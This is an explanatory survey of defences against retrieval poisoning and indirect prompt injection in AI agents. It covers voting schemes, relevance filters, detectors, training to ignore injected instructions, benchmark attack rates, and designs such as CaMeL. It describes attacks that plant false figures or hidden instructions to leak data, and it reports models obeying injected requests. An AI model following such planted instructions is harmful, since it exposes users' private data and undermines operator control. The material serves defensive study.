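Reducing each answer to keywords loses a lot of information, which matters most when the system has to write something longer than a number. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead. The main model first answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets tie for largest, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. The main model then writes the final answer from the full text of that set.

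In the example with ten pages, the seven that agree on $15,000 would pass the filter together. If two of those seven were replaced, the pages would split 5 to 5, and search rank would break the tie.

The clearest gain came when GPT-4o mini wrote short biographies, which another model scored out of 100. When the lowest-ranked of ten documents contained an injected instruction, ReliabilityRAG scored 79, RobustRAG 61 and standard RAG 10. With no attack, the scores were 80, 61 and 81, so ReliabilityRAG was only one point below standard RAG.

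Shen and colleagues prove that if an attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker makes few enough errors, the chance of a planted document entering the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With a perfect checker, the method removes all planted documents as long as they make up less than half of the total. The checker they used, however, has about 91% accuracy on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one.

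The proof also assumes that a planted document leads to an answer that contradicts the honest ones. An instruction to give the correct limit and then add a link to a fraudulent website might not count as a contradiction, and it would enter the final context because whole documents do.

The two groups disagree about whether to trust search rank. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades, so attackers will struggle to reach the top results. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rank because attackers can influence it. The answer probably depends on the search system, since web search engines take a site's authority into account and standard RAG doesn't. In standard RAG, favouring high-ranked documents could help an attacker who has optimised a planted text for retrieval.

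### Voting with embeddings

Answering from every passage separately takes time. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) moves the vote to before the model writes anything. The system retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible sets of three, and represents each set by its passages' embeddings. It then looks for the set at the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the 56. It averages the embeddings of the three passages in that set, weighting those closest to the question more heavily, and passes the result to the model.

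This works only if most of the sets contain no planted passage. With K passages, sets of size n and r planted passages, the condition is

C(K − r, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from K. With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, which is a majority. With two, only 20 are. The main tests poisoned "20%" of the eight passages, which comes to 1.6, so any question that received two planted passages was outside the guarantee.

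With Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 46% of questions without a defence, 9% with RobustRAG and 1% with PRA-RAG. Under attack, RobustRAG answered slightly more questions correctly than PRA-RAG (66% compared with 62%), but it took 27.0 seconds per question, while PRA-RAG took 6.0.

The guarantee limits how far poisoning can move the combined embedding, but it doesn't directly limit changes to the answer. In that test the certified limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Patil's change from $15,000 to $65,000 moved a passage's embedding by only about 0.02 radians, although with a different embedding model. Poisoning could therefore introduce a false figure and stay well within the 70-degree limit, so the case for PRA-RAG depends on its experimental results.

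### Keeping only the relevant sentences

An injected instruction usually has little to do with the user's question. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) uses this fact to remove injected instructions without trying to recognise them. The next section covers programs that do try to recognise them.

MINE splits the retrieved text into spans of at least 50 characters, usually a sentence or two, and looks for a group of spans with a high score:

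score = −½ ln(1 − s²) − 0.4V

Here s is the cosine similarity between the question and the centre of the group, and V is the average squared distance of the spans from that centre. The first term rewards relevance to the question and comes from a simplified formula for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The second term penalises a group whose spans are about different things.

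Suppose a group of sentences about income limits has an s of 0.8 and a V of 0.3. Its score is 0.51 − 0.12, or 0.39. Adding an instruction to advertise shoes might lower s to 0.75 and raise V to 0.5, which would cut the score to 0.41 − 0.20, or 0.21. Checking every possible group would take too long, so MINE gives each span a weight and adjusts all the weights together in 20 small steps. It then keeps the spans with the highest weights, 5 in short contexts and 40 in long ones.

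The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The attack success rate is the share of questions on which the model produced the attacker's output, except in InjecAgent, where it is the share of properly formed responses that called the attacker's tool.

| Test | Accuracy without MINE | Accuracy with MINE | Attack success without MINE | Attack success with MINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inj-SQuAD: short passages | 39.4% | 91.9% | 70.5% | 0.6% |
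| Inj-TriviaQA: short trivia passages | 40.1% | 94.0% | 68.2% | 0.5% |
| LC-Inj-SQuAD: about 4,000 words each | 29.9% | 89.3% | 75.5% | 0.4% |
| InjecAgent: harmful tool calls by agents | Not measured | Not measured | 96.5% | 2.1% |
| Adaptive attack, short passages | 13.7% | 85.5% | 90.2% | 4.8% |
| Adaptive attack, long passages | 2.9% | 65.1% | 98.9% | 23.2% |

Both parts of the score matter. When Phan and colleagues ranked spans by similarity to the question alone, attacks on the short passages succeeded 7.6% of the time instead of 0.6%.

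The adaptive attacker knew the algorithm and all its settings, and disguised the instructions as text on the document's topic. In long contexts, this worked on 23.2% of questions. MINE still did better than the other defences that left the system usable. The next best, which repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, let 39.8% of these attacks through and answered 58.5% of questions correctly. But a 23.2% attack success rate is too high for an assistant that can send email or make payments.

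MINE would not remove the $65,000 passage, because it is highly relevant to the question and close in meaning to its neighbours. Phan and colleagues treat poisoning as a different problem for this reason. MINE would probably not remove a false income hidden in an applicant's letter either.

### Detecting planted falsehoods

A detector for planted falsehoods needs some signal other than relevance. In *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026) look for one in the reranker, a model that many systems use to reorder passages after the first search. The reranker reads the question and a passage together and computes a relevance score. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, contain more detail than the score itself.

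Their detector, CEG-RAG, is trained on these activations to detect whether a set of retrieved passages contains poison and which passages are suspect. It then replaces the suspect passages to keep the context the same size. On three question-answering datasets, it detected more than 85% of poisoned sets with very few false alarms, and reduced the attack success rate by 88.74% on average.

Results like these depend on planted text looking different from genuine text in some way. Xu and colleagues warn that attacks increasingly use fluent passages that fit the collection, whereas many filters are built on the assumption that planted text stands out. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) adds that the designers of existing attacks typically didn't try to avoid detection. A detector that works against those attacks may therefore do worse against an attacker who does try.

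### When attackers supply most of the passages

Voting fails when an attacker controls most of the votes. PoisonedRAG, for example, could fill all five places in the context. Retrieving more passages raises the number an attacker needs, but writing another passage takes very little effort. Counting one vote per website would help more, at least against attackers with only one website.

When most of the retrieved passages are planted, *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove them before they can determine the answer. An attacker who generates several passages for the same question tends to produce similar ones, so TrustRAG sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and removes any cluster whose passages are suspiciously similar. It also checks how many words the passages share, to avoid discarding genuine passages grouped with a single planted one.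 The model then compares the remaining passages with its own knowledge and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

Legitimate pages can also form a tight cluster, for example if ten charities copy the agency's wording. But in tests with the model Mistral Nemo, the clustering step alone lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 points when nobody was attacking.

Against a single planted passage, most of the protection came from the model's own knowledge. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from more than one document, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 68% of questions without a defence, 54% with clustering alone, and 13% when the defence also used the model's own knowledge. On Natural Questions, the model was right 70% of the time without retrieving anything, about the same as with standard RAG, but it would know much less about a benefits agency's internal rules.

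### When only one passage has the answer

Sometimes only one of ten passages mentions the exemption an applicant needs. If the model answers "I don't know" from each of the other nine, the vote is 1 to 0, and one planted passage is enough for a tie. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone unless useful honest passages outnumber planted ones.

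That reply is fair for anonymous web pages, but less so when the one accurate page belongs to the agency. A person would believe the agency over nine strangers, but a plain vote gives every page equal weight.

Preferring higher-ranked documents doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the agency's page ranks first and gives the new limit of $15,600, while nine other pages still give $15,000. ReliabilityRAG finds the largest consistent set before it uses rank, so it would drop the agency's page. The version for larger collections draws 20 small samples and favours higher-ranked documents, but with its default settings the top document would appear in only about four of them.

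Filters can lose correct but rare information in a similar way. RobustRAG's keyword rule drops a correct figure that only one of ten answers contains, just as it drops a planted one. MINE reduced accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly, scoring 92.2% on clean short passages against 92.5% for standard RAG. But for the long-passage test, Phan and colleagues kept only questions that one short extract could answer, so the results provide little evidence about how MINE handles answers spread across several sentences.

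An operator can reduce the harm by showing the disagreement. The assistant could tell the applicant that most pages give $15,000 but the agency's own page gives $15,600, and link to both. This keeps a correct figure in the answer even when few pages give it, but it also does the same for a planted false one.

### When a question needs several passages

An applicant with two children may need the base limit from one page and the amount per child from another. Neither page alone contains the answer, so a model that reads them separately may reply "I don't know" to each. ReliabilityRAG combines the documents it selected for the final answer, but its tested version has already removed every document that led to "I don't know".

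The measured harm varies by dataset and model. In tests by Zhou and colleagues with no attack, RobustRAG lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy by 24 points on HotpotQA, from 78% to 54%, and by 12 points on Natural Questions. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 55% to 44% with the older model Vicuna 7B but rose slightly with Mistral 7B.

Larger groups are the simplest remedy. If RobustRAG reads ten passages in pairs, the model can combine the two in each pair, but one planted passage can then spoil one of only five votes. In one of the tests by Xiang and colleagues, groups of three removed a 7-point loss of accuracy, but fewer answers could be certified. RobustRAG also groups passages by rank, so the two pages an applicant needs may still end up in different groups.

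Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking the question into parts and voting on each. The assistant would ask for the base limit, then for the amount per child, and then calculate the total. In *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026) present a related defence for systems that store knowledge as a graph of connected facts. It splits a question into ordered steps, checks each for inconsistencies, and repairs the part of the graph that the step relies on. They report that this recovered a large fraction of the performance lost to poisoning. Splitting a question also adds a risk, because an error in an early step carries through to the final answer. If planted pages win the vote on the amount per child, the assistant will add a false figure to a correct one and get the wrong limit.

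## The case for training models to ignore instructions in retrieved text

Voting requires several passages to compare, and signature checks require a publisher who signs the text. Neither works for an applicant's uploaded letter, because there is only one copy and it comes from a stranger. The assistant still has to read the letter to do its job. If the model learned to treat outside text as information rather than instructions, the whole letter could go into the context and an instruction inside it would have no effect.

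This approach trains the model to ignore injected instructions instead of trying to keep them out of its input. Supporters point to attack rates that have fallen steeply since 2025, and they argue that training avoids the coverage lost with an allowlist and the extra model calls needed for a vote.

### Marking and ranking

The model first needs some sign of which text came from outside. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to mark this text without training the model. The software can put a boundary marker before and after the text, insert a special character between all its words, or convert it into an encoding that a capable model can still read. The operator then explains the marking in the model's instructions and tells it not to obey anything marked this way.

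A boundary marker is the easiest of these defenses to defeat, because an attacker who guesses it can fake the end of the retrieved text and add instructions that appear to come from outside it. A mark between all the words is harder to imitate. On the GPT models of the time, marking cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2%.

Marking shows the model where text came from, but the model must also use that information to decide which instructions to follow. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to rank instructions by source, much as the Model Spec now does. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted. Training treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

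Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text is difficult because legitimate documents often contain instructions too. For example, an agency's web page might tell people to attach three months of payslips. An assistant helping an applicant should pass that on to her, but it shouldn't look for the payslips itself. If she asks it to fill in a form the way a letter describes, she has given the letter some authority. A model that ignored every instruction in outside text would be safe but not very useful, so developers have to test models on ordinary tasks as well as attacks.

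### Training on planted instructions

Sizhe Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) developed StruQ, a method that uses reserved markers to separate the operator's instruction from the data in the model's input. A filter deletes anything in the data that resembles those markers, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on chosen examples. Some of these had an extra instruction planted in the data, and the correct response always ignored it.

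SecAlign (2024), a successor from an overlapping team, also shows the model the response to avoid. For the benefits assistant, one training pair could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Operator's instruction | State the income limit for a single person. |
| Outside text | "The limit for a single person is $15,000 a year," followed by a planted request to list three cheeses |
| Preferred response | The limit is $15,000 a year. |
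| Rejected response | Cheddar, Brie and Gouda. |

A developer can produce such pairs automatically by planting an instruction from one example in the data of another, ordinary example. Nobody has to judge the responses by hand.

SecAlign trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p₁/r₁) − ln(p₂/r₂)])

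Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's current probabilities of giving the preferred and the rejected response, and r₁ and r₂ are the same probabilities before this training began. The setting β controls how strongly a change in the model's probabilities affects the loss, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Before training changes either response's probability, the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred response twice as likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the bracket becomes ln 2 + ln 100, or 5.3. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.46. Most of that drop comes from making the rejected response, the list of cheeses, less likely. StruQ has no term for the rejected response, so it lowers its probability only indirectly.

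Neither method creates a barrier inside the model. StruQ's filter stops an attacker from forging the markers because it runs as ordinary code, but how the model treats the text between them is still a learned tendency.

### Training against an automated attacker

A fixed set of examples covers only attacks that someone has already thought of, so some developers train models against another AI system that searches for new attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) used such a system, called an automated red team, to write injections that target sensitive information in realistic scenarios, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request.

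According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests, the company trained Astra against an attacker called GPT-Red while trying to preserve the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks. In this kind of training, the attacker looks for an instruction that works, the developer trains the model to resist it, and the attacker then has to find another.

The main worry is that the model may learn to resist GPT-Red, the attacker used in training, but not other attackers. OpenAI's internal injection tests also use GPT-Red, so results from outside testers deserve more weight. For its tests of jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its safety rules, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to create training data.

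### Screening the text first

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case text with and without an injected instruction. It runs alongside the main model, so an operator can add one without retraining anything. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists classifiers first among five defences the company added around its trained Gemini models. Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

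False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on about 8 web pages per million. In a million pages, a classifier that catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages would catch all or nearly all of the 8, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless pages. An assistant that refused every flagged page would therefore reject far more harmless pages than poisoned ones. The ratio is better for emails and uploaded letters if injections are more common there, but operators seldom know how common they are.

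Classifiers are more useful as a second layer of defence behind a model trained to ignore instructions in retrieved text than as the only defence. If the model already resists most injections, the operator can set the classifier to flag only the clearest cases.

### How far attack rates have fallen

Google's early results were modest. SecurityWeek describes one attack from the company's 2025 paper on this training, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The attack needs no knowledge of how the model works. It generates candidate instructions, tries them on the model, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones. In an email scenario, its success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to a still high 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on adversarial data.

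The figures for 2026 are much lower. Many come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that runs competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. The 28 scenarios cover coding, using a computer through its screen, and calling other tools. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a seriously harmful action, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

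Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results on 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

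| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, success within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, success within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| OpenAI's internal indirect attacks, success per query | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |

Scores are comparable within a row but mostly not between rows. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on the smaller set of Gray Swan attacks and 27.0% on the larger one, so comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% would be misleading.

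OpenAI also tested how agents respond to instructions they come across during another task. It gave an agent a browsing task and a simulated message board full of improper requests, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke failures, so the 52% doesn't reflect ordinary use, but the difference between the two models is still large.

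Newer models aren't always better at resisting injected instructions. GPT-5.5 scored 20.8% on the smaller Gray Swan set, where higher is worse, and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same. The smaller variants of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. An operator who picks a cheap model to read incoming letters may be choosing the most vulnerable one in the family for a task where resistance matters most.

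### Why one model has many attack rates

Anthropic tested several models against attackers who had refined their methods. The table covers each model with extended thinking (reasoning before it acts) but no extra safeguards. It shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
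| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |

Mythos 5 was among the safest models for coding but close to the worst in a browser, a difference that a single figure for "resistance to prompt injection" would hide. The ranking also doesn't follow general ability, since Sonnet 5 did far better than the more capable Mythos 5 in the browser test. This suggests that robustness depends more on what a model was trained to resist than on how capable it is.

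The kind of text probably explains some of the variation. Code and program output are fairly regular, so a stray request stands out. A web page or screenshot mixes menus, adverts, notices and buttons, many of which legitimately tell the reader to do something. The route an attack takes also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attacks reached GPT-5.6 directly in the chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content.

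The attackers also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the setting. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser test, professional human testers had 10 attempts per scenario. Some of the higher browser rates may reflect better attacks.

Safeguards outside the model reduce successful attacks further. In coding, probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of vulnerable scenarios from 13 to 4. In the browser test, Anthropic added "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second classifier that can block dangerous actions, a defence covered in the next section. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios.

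That zero is weak evidence for training, because auto mode also reduced the attack success rate against Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero. If Mythos 5 can reach the same score as a model that started at 3.7%, the safeguards must account for most of the result. Even for the combined system, zero failures in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of about 2% in similar scenarios.

A system can also be more vulnerable to injection than its main model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes extra safeguards that stop the model from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. When they trigger, an older model can take over the request. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, notes that browser attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time without auto mode, but 21 of the 29 successes were against a fallback model, usually Opus 4.8. Counting only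 the other eight gives a rate of about 0.7%. In the coding test, every successful attack was against a fallback model. An operator who sends some requests to a different model, whether for safety or to save money, needs to know how often attacks succeed against both models.

### What happens over many attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

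P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 2% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. (Opus 5's 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark already covers 15 attempts, so it would be a mistake to put it into this formula as p.)

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula usually gives an overestimate. The next table applies it to three sets of published results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

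| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

Some tasks are much more vulnerable to attack than others. If attacks succeed half the time on 4 of 100 tasks and never on the other 96, the average success rate is 2% per attempt. But 20 attempts on a randomly chosen task have only about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once, because only four of the tasks are vulnerable.

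The computer-use results for Opus 5 follow this pattern. Its 0.54% attack success rate works out to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts (200 in each of 14 scenarios), all in one scenario. If the risk had been the same in every scenario, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 9 of the 14.

The results are good for most tasks, but a few remain vulnerable. In the vulnerable scenario, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, so an attacker with 200 tries could expect about 15 successes. An operator whose assistant resembles that scenario faces a higher risk than the average suggests.

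Attempts may also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Someone who finds an instruction that works can also put it on a public page, where it may work on every agent that reads it, so one success could expose thousands of users. However, repeated attempts give the operator more chances to notice the attack, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking.

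### Whether injection can be fixed

The main objection to training is that earlier defences also scored well until researchers tailored attacks to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including Spotlighting, StruQ and a later version of SecAlign. For most of the 12, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

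Google had also found in its own tests that standard defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but did worse against attacks that adapted to them, SecurityBrief reported. Testing a model on a list of old attacks mostly shows whether it has learned to resist those particular attacks.

Developers have accepted this criticism. Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* in warning that fixed test sets can give false confidence, and has retired a benchmark on which its models scored at or near the maximum. Its coding, computer-use and browser tests all use attackers who refined their methods, yet attack success rates still fell sharply from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Objections based on 2025 defences don't account for that drop.

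However, those tests could have been harder. The coding attacker practised only on earlier models, so it had no chance to look for weaknesses specific to Opus 5. The Gray Swan attacks also came from a competition against other models. The most important test here is direct attack by skilled people who have time and a reason to persist. Anthropic used to report results from a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the latest model directly for rewards, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the card.

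David C argues in a post for the National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because models have no internal boundary between instructions and data. This argument still applies when attack rates fall. He advises designers to plan for the remaining risk and limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds, and suggests that language models may be unsuitable for uses that can't tolerate that risk. OpenAI took a similar position in December 2025, when it wrote in a discussion of its Atlas browser that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams against people.

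*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* is more optimistic and calls prompt injection "approaching solved". In its view, users can in practice assume their agents won't fall for an injection, at least for now. But it also stresses the difference between a 0.1% failure rate and zero. By the formula above, a thousand independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

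Because of training, injection attacks that usually worked now rarely succeed, at least against the best models. But training can't provide a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes, as a vote can. If 0.2% of attempts succeed, an office that receives 500 malicious letters should expect about one to work. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the assistant can do. Staff can correct a wrong reply to one applicant, but they can't undo an email containing everyone's bank details.

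### Ignoring commands but believing falsehoods

These figures all concern injected instructions, so a model could reach zero on all of them and still tell the applicant that the limit is $65,000.

SecAlign teaches a model to ignore the commands in outside text but still rely on its facts. In the pair above, the preferred response gives the limit as $15,000 only because the outside text does. If someone had changed that figure to $65,000, the same training would have rewarded the model for repeating $65,000.

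The benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem, because an attack in the Gray Swan scenarios counts as successful only if it leads to a harmful action. An agent that repeated a planted figure would pass. Injection classifiers also miss planted figures, as Karunanidhi's test showed.

A capable model may sometimes flag a false passage as doubtful, but Zscaler's test with the fake DeBank site showed that this can depend on having the real source for comparison. If the passage gives a local benefit limit that changes every January, the model may have no other source to check it against.

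Some text also falls between an instruction and a fact. A planted passage could state that applicants must now send their documents to a new address. A well-trained model would not send anything there itself, but it might well give applicants the address, because its job is to tell them what the agency requires. The applicants would then follow the instruction themselves.

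## The case for limiting what injected text can do

Training can't guarantee that a model will ignore every injected instruction, so supporters of limits plan for the times when it obeys one. They want safety to depend on rules that run as ordinary code outside the model, where injected text can't rewrite them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues recommend deliberately building agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks, as Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

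### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can hide an instruction in the untrusted content that tells the model to send the private data out. If an operator removes any one of the three abilities, the theft fails even if the model fully obeys the instruction.

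Suppose the benefits agency builds an agent that can open case files, read uploaded letters and send email. Removing its ability to send email would reduce its usefulness least, because staff would only have to press "send" themselves. Without the case files, it could answer only general questions, and without the letters, staff would have to read them all. Willison also thinks the outgoing channel is generally the easiest part to remove without making a system much less useful.

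It is hard to find every channel through which a model can send data. It can request a web address, load an image, or show the user a link to click. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes several cases where a company had restricted these channels but missed one. Salesforce allowed its agent to load images from an approved domain that had expired, so researchers registered the domain and received customer data. In July 2026 Ayush Paul found a gap in the address rule for Claude's web fetch tool. The tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched, which a malicious site could use to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

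In both cases the model stayed within the rule, which allowed something its designers hadn't considered. Persuasion can't change what code enforces, but code protects only the routes that someone remembered to cover.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted letters and can make payments or delete files is dangerous even if it has no private data.

### Lockdown Mode

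OpenAI's Lockdown Mode mostly removes the outgoing channel from ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones. No request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server receives nothing, whatever address the model tries to open, and no model has to judge whether a request looks suspicious. The setting also turns off agent mode and deep research, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files.

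The stored copies make source drift worse. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, warns that search results may be stale.

Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In organisation-managed workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay on, and data can still leak through an app that can write somewhere an attacker can see. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents all data theft. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed the mode and reached a user's entire chat history before OpenAI patched the flaw.

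### Asking someone to approve each action

Many products let the agent keep its abilities and ask the user to approve risky actions. This works badly because people who see many requests stop reading them. According to Willison, Anthropic tested this approach on 1,053 paid developers by replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it.

Anthropic's auto mode has a classifier decide instead, and the company calculated that it would have blocked 89% of the same commands. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. Willison agrees that this is better than constant approval requests but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part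 of the job. The classifier also makes mistakes, and the designs below try to replace its judgement with a rule.

### One email task through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses one model to plan actions and another to read untrusted text. The planning model never sees that text, and the model that reads it can't act. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

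The planner is a language model that receives only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When a step requires understanding the email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, the reader, which has no tools.

| Step | What happens | Where the result came from |
|---|---|---|
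| Plan | The planner turns the request into a program | The user |
| Fetch | The interpreter gets the last email and stores it out of the planner's sight | The email |
| Extract | The reader finds Bob's address in the email | The email |
| Check | The interpreter compares the address and its label with the rule for sending email | |
| Send | The interpreter sends the reminder if the address is trusted, and otherwise asks the user | |

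Suppose an attacker wrote the email and included an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The planner never receives that instruction. The reader might follow it, but the reader can't send anything, and the program has no step for forwarding mail.

A cleverer attacker would tell the reader to return a different address for Bob. Willison's earlier Dual LLM pattern had the same two models but no defence against this, so the message would have gone to the attacker. CaMeL gives each value a label that records its sources and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design. The address came from the email, so it keeps the email's label, and the interpreter won't treat it as trusted just because the reader returned it. These labels resemble the trust labels that RAGShield puts on documents, but CaMeL checks them before each action.

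The interpreter can use the record of permitted readers to block another kind of leak. If only agency staff may read a case file, the interpreter can refuse to send a summary of it to an outside address, even one the user often writes to.

Someone has to write and update these rules. If they are too strict, the system keeps asking the user for approval, which brings back the problem in Anthropic's test. The planner also has to write its program before the system reads the email, so it can't handle a request such as "do what this email asks".

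### How many tasks CaMeL loses

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, with attacks planted in the text that the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests, nearly all attacks were stopped and task performance was comparable. Later tests confirm the security but show a much larger loss in task performance.

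*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a rival design, also called SecureClaw. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reruns CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests it on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark where the right next step often depends on what the agent has just read. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Test | With CaMeL | For comparison |
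|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*: 97 AgentDojo tasks | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*: 16 banking tasks, three runs each | 37.5% | 66.7% with CaMeL's label rules off |
| Ma and colleagues: 60 AgentDyn tasks | 0% | 46.7% for GPT-4o mini with no defence |

None of the 629 attacks in the SecureClaw comparison succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent failed seven tasks in ten. Users of an agent that fails this often will be tempted to turn the protection off.

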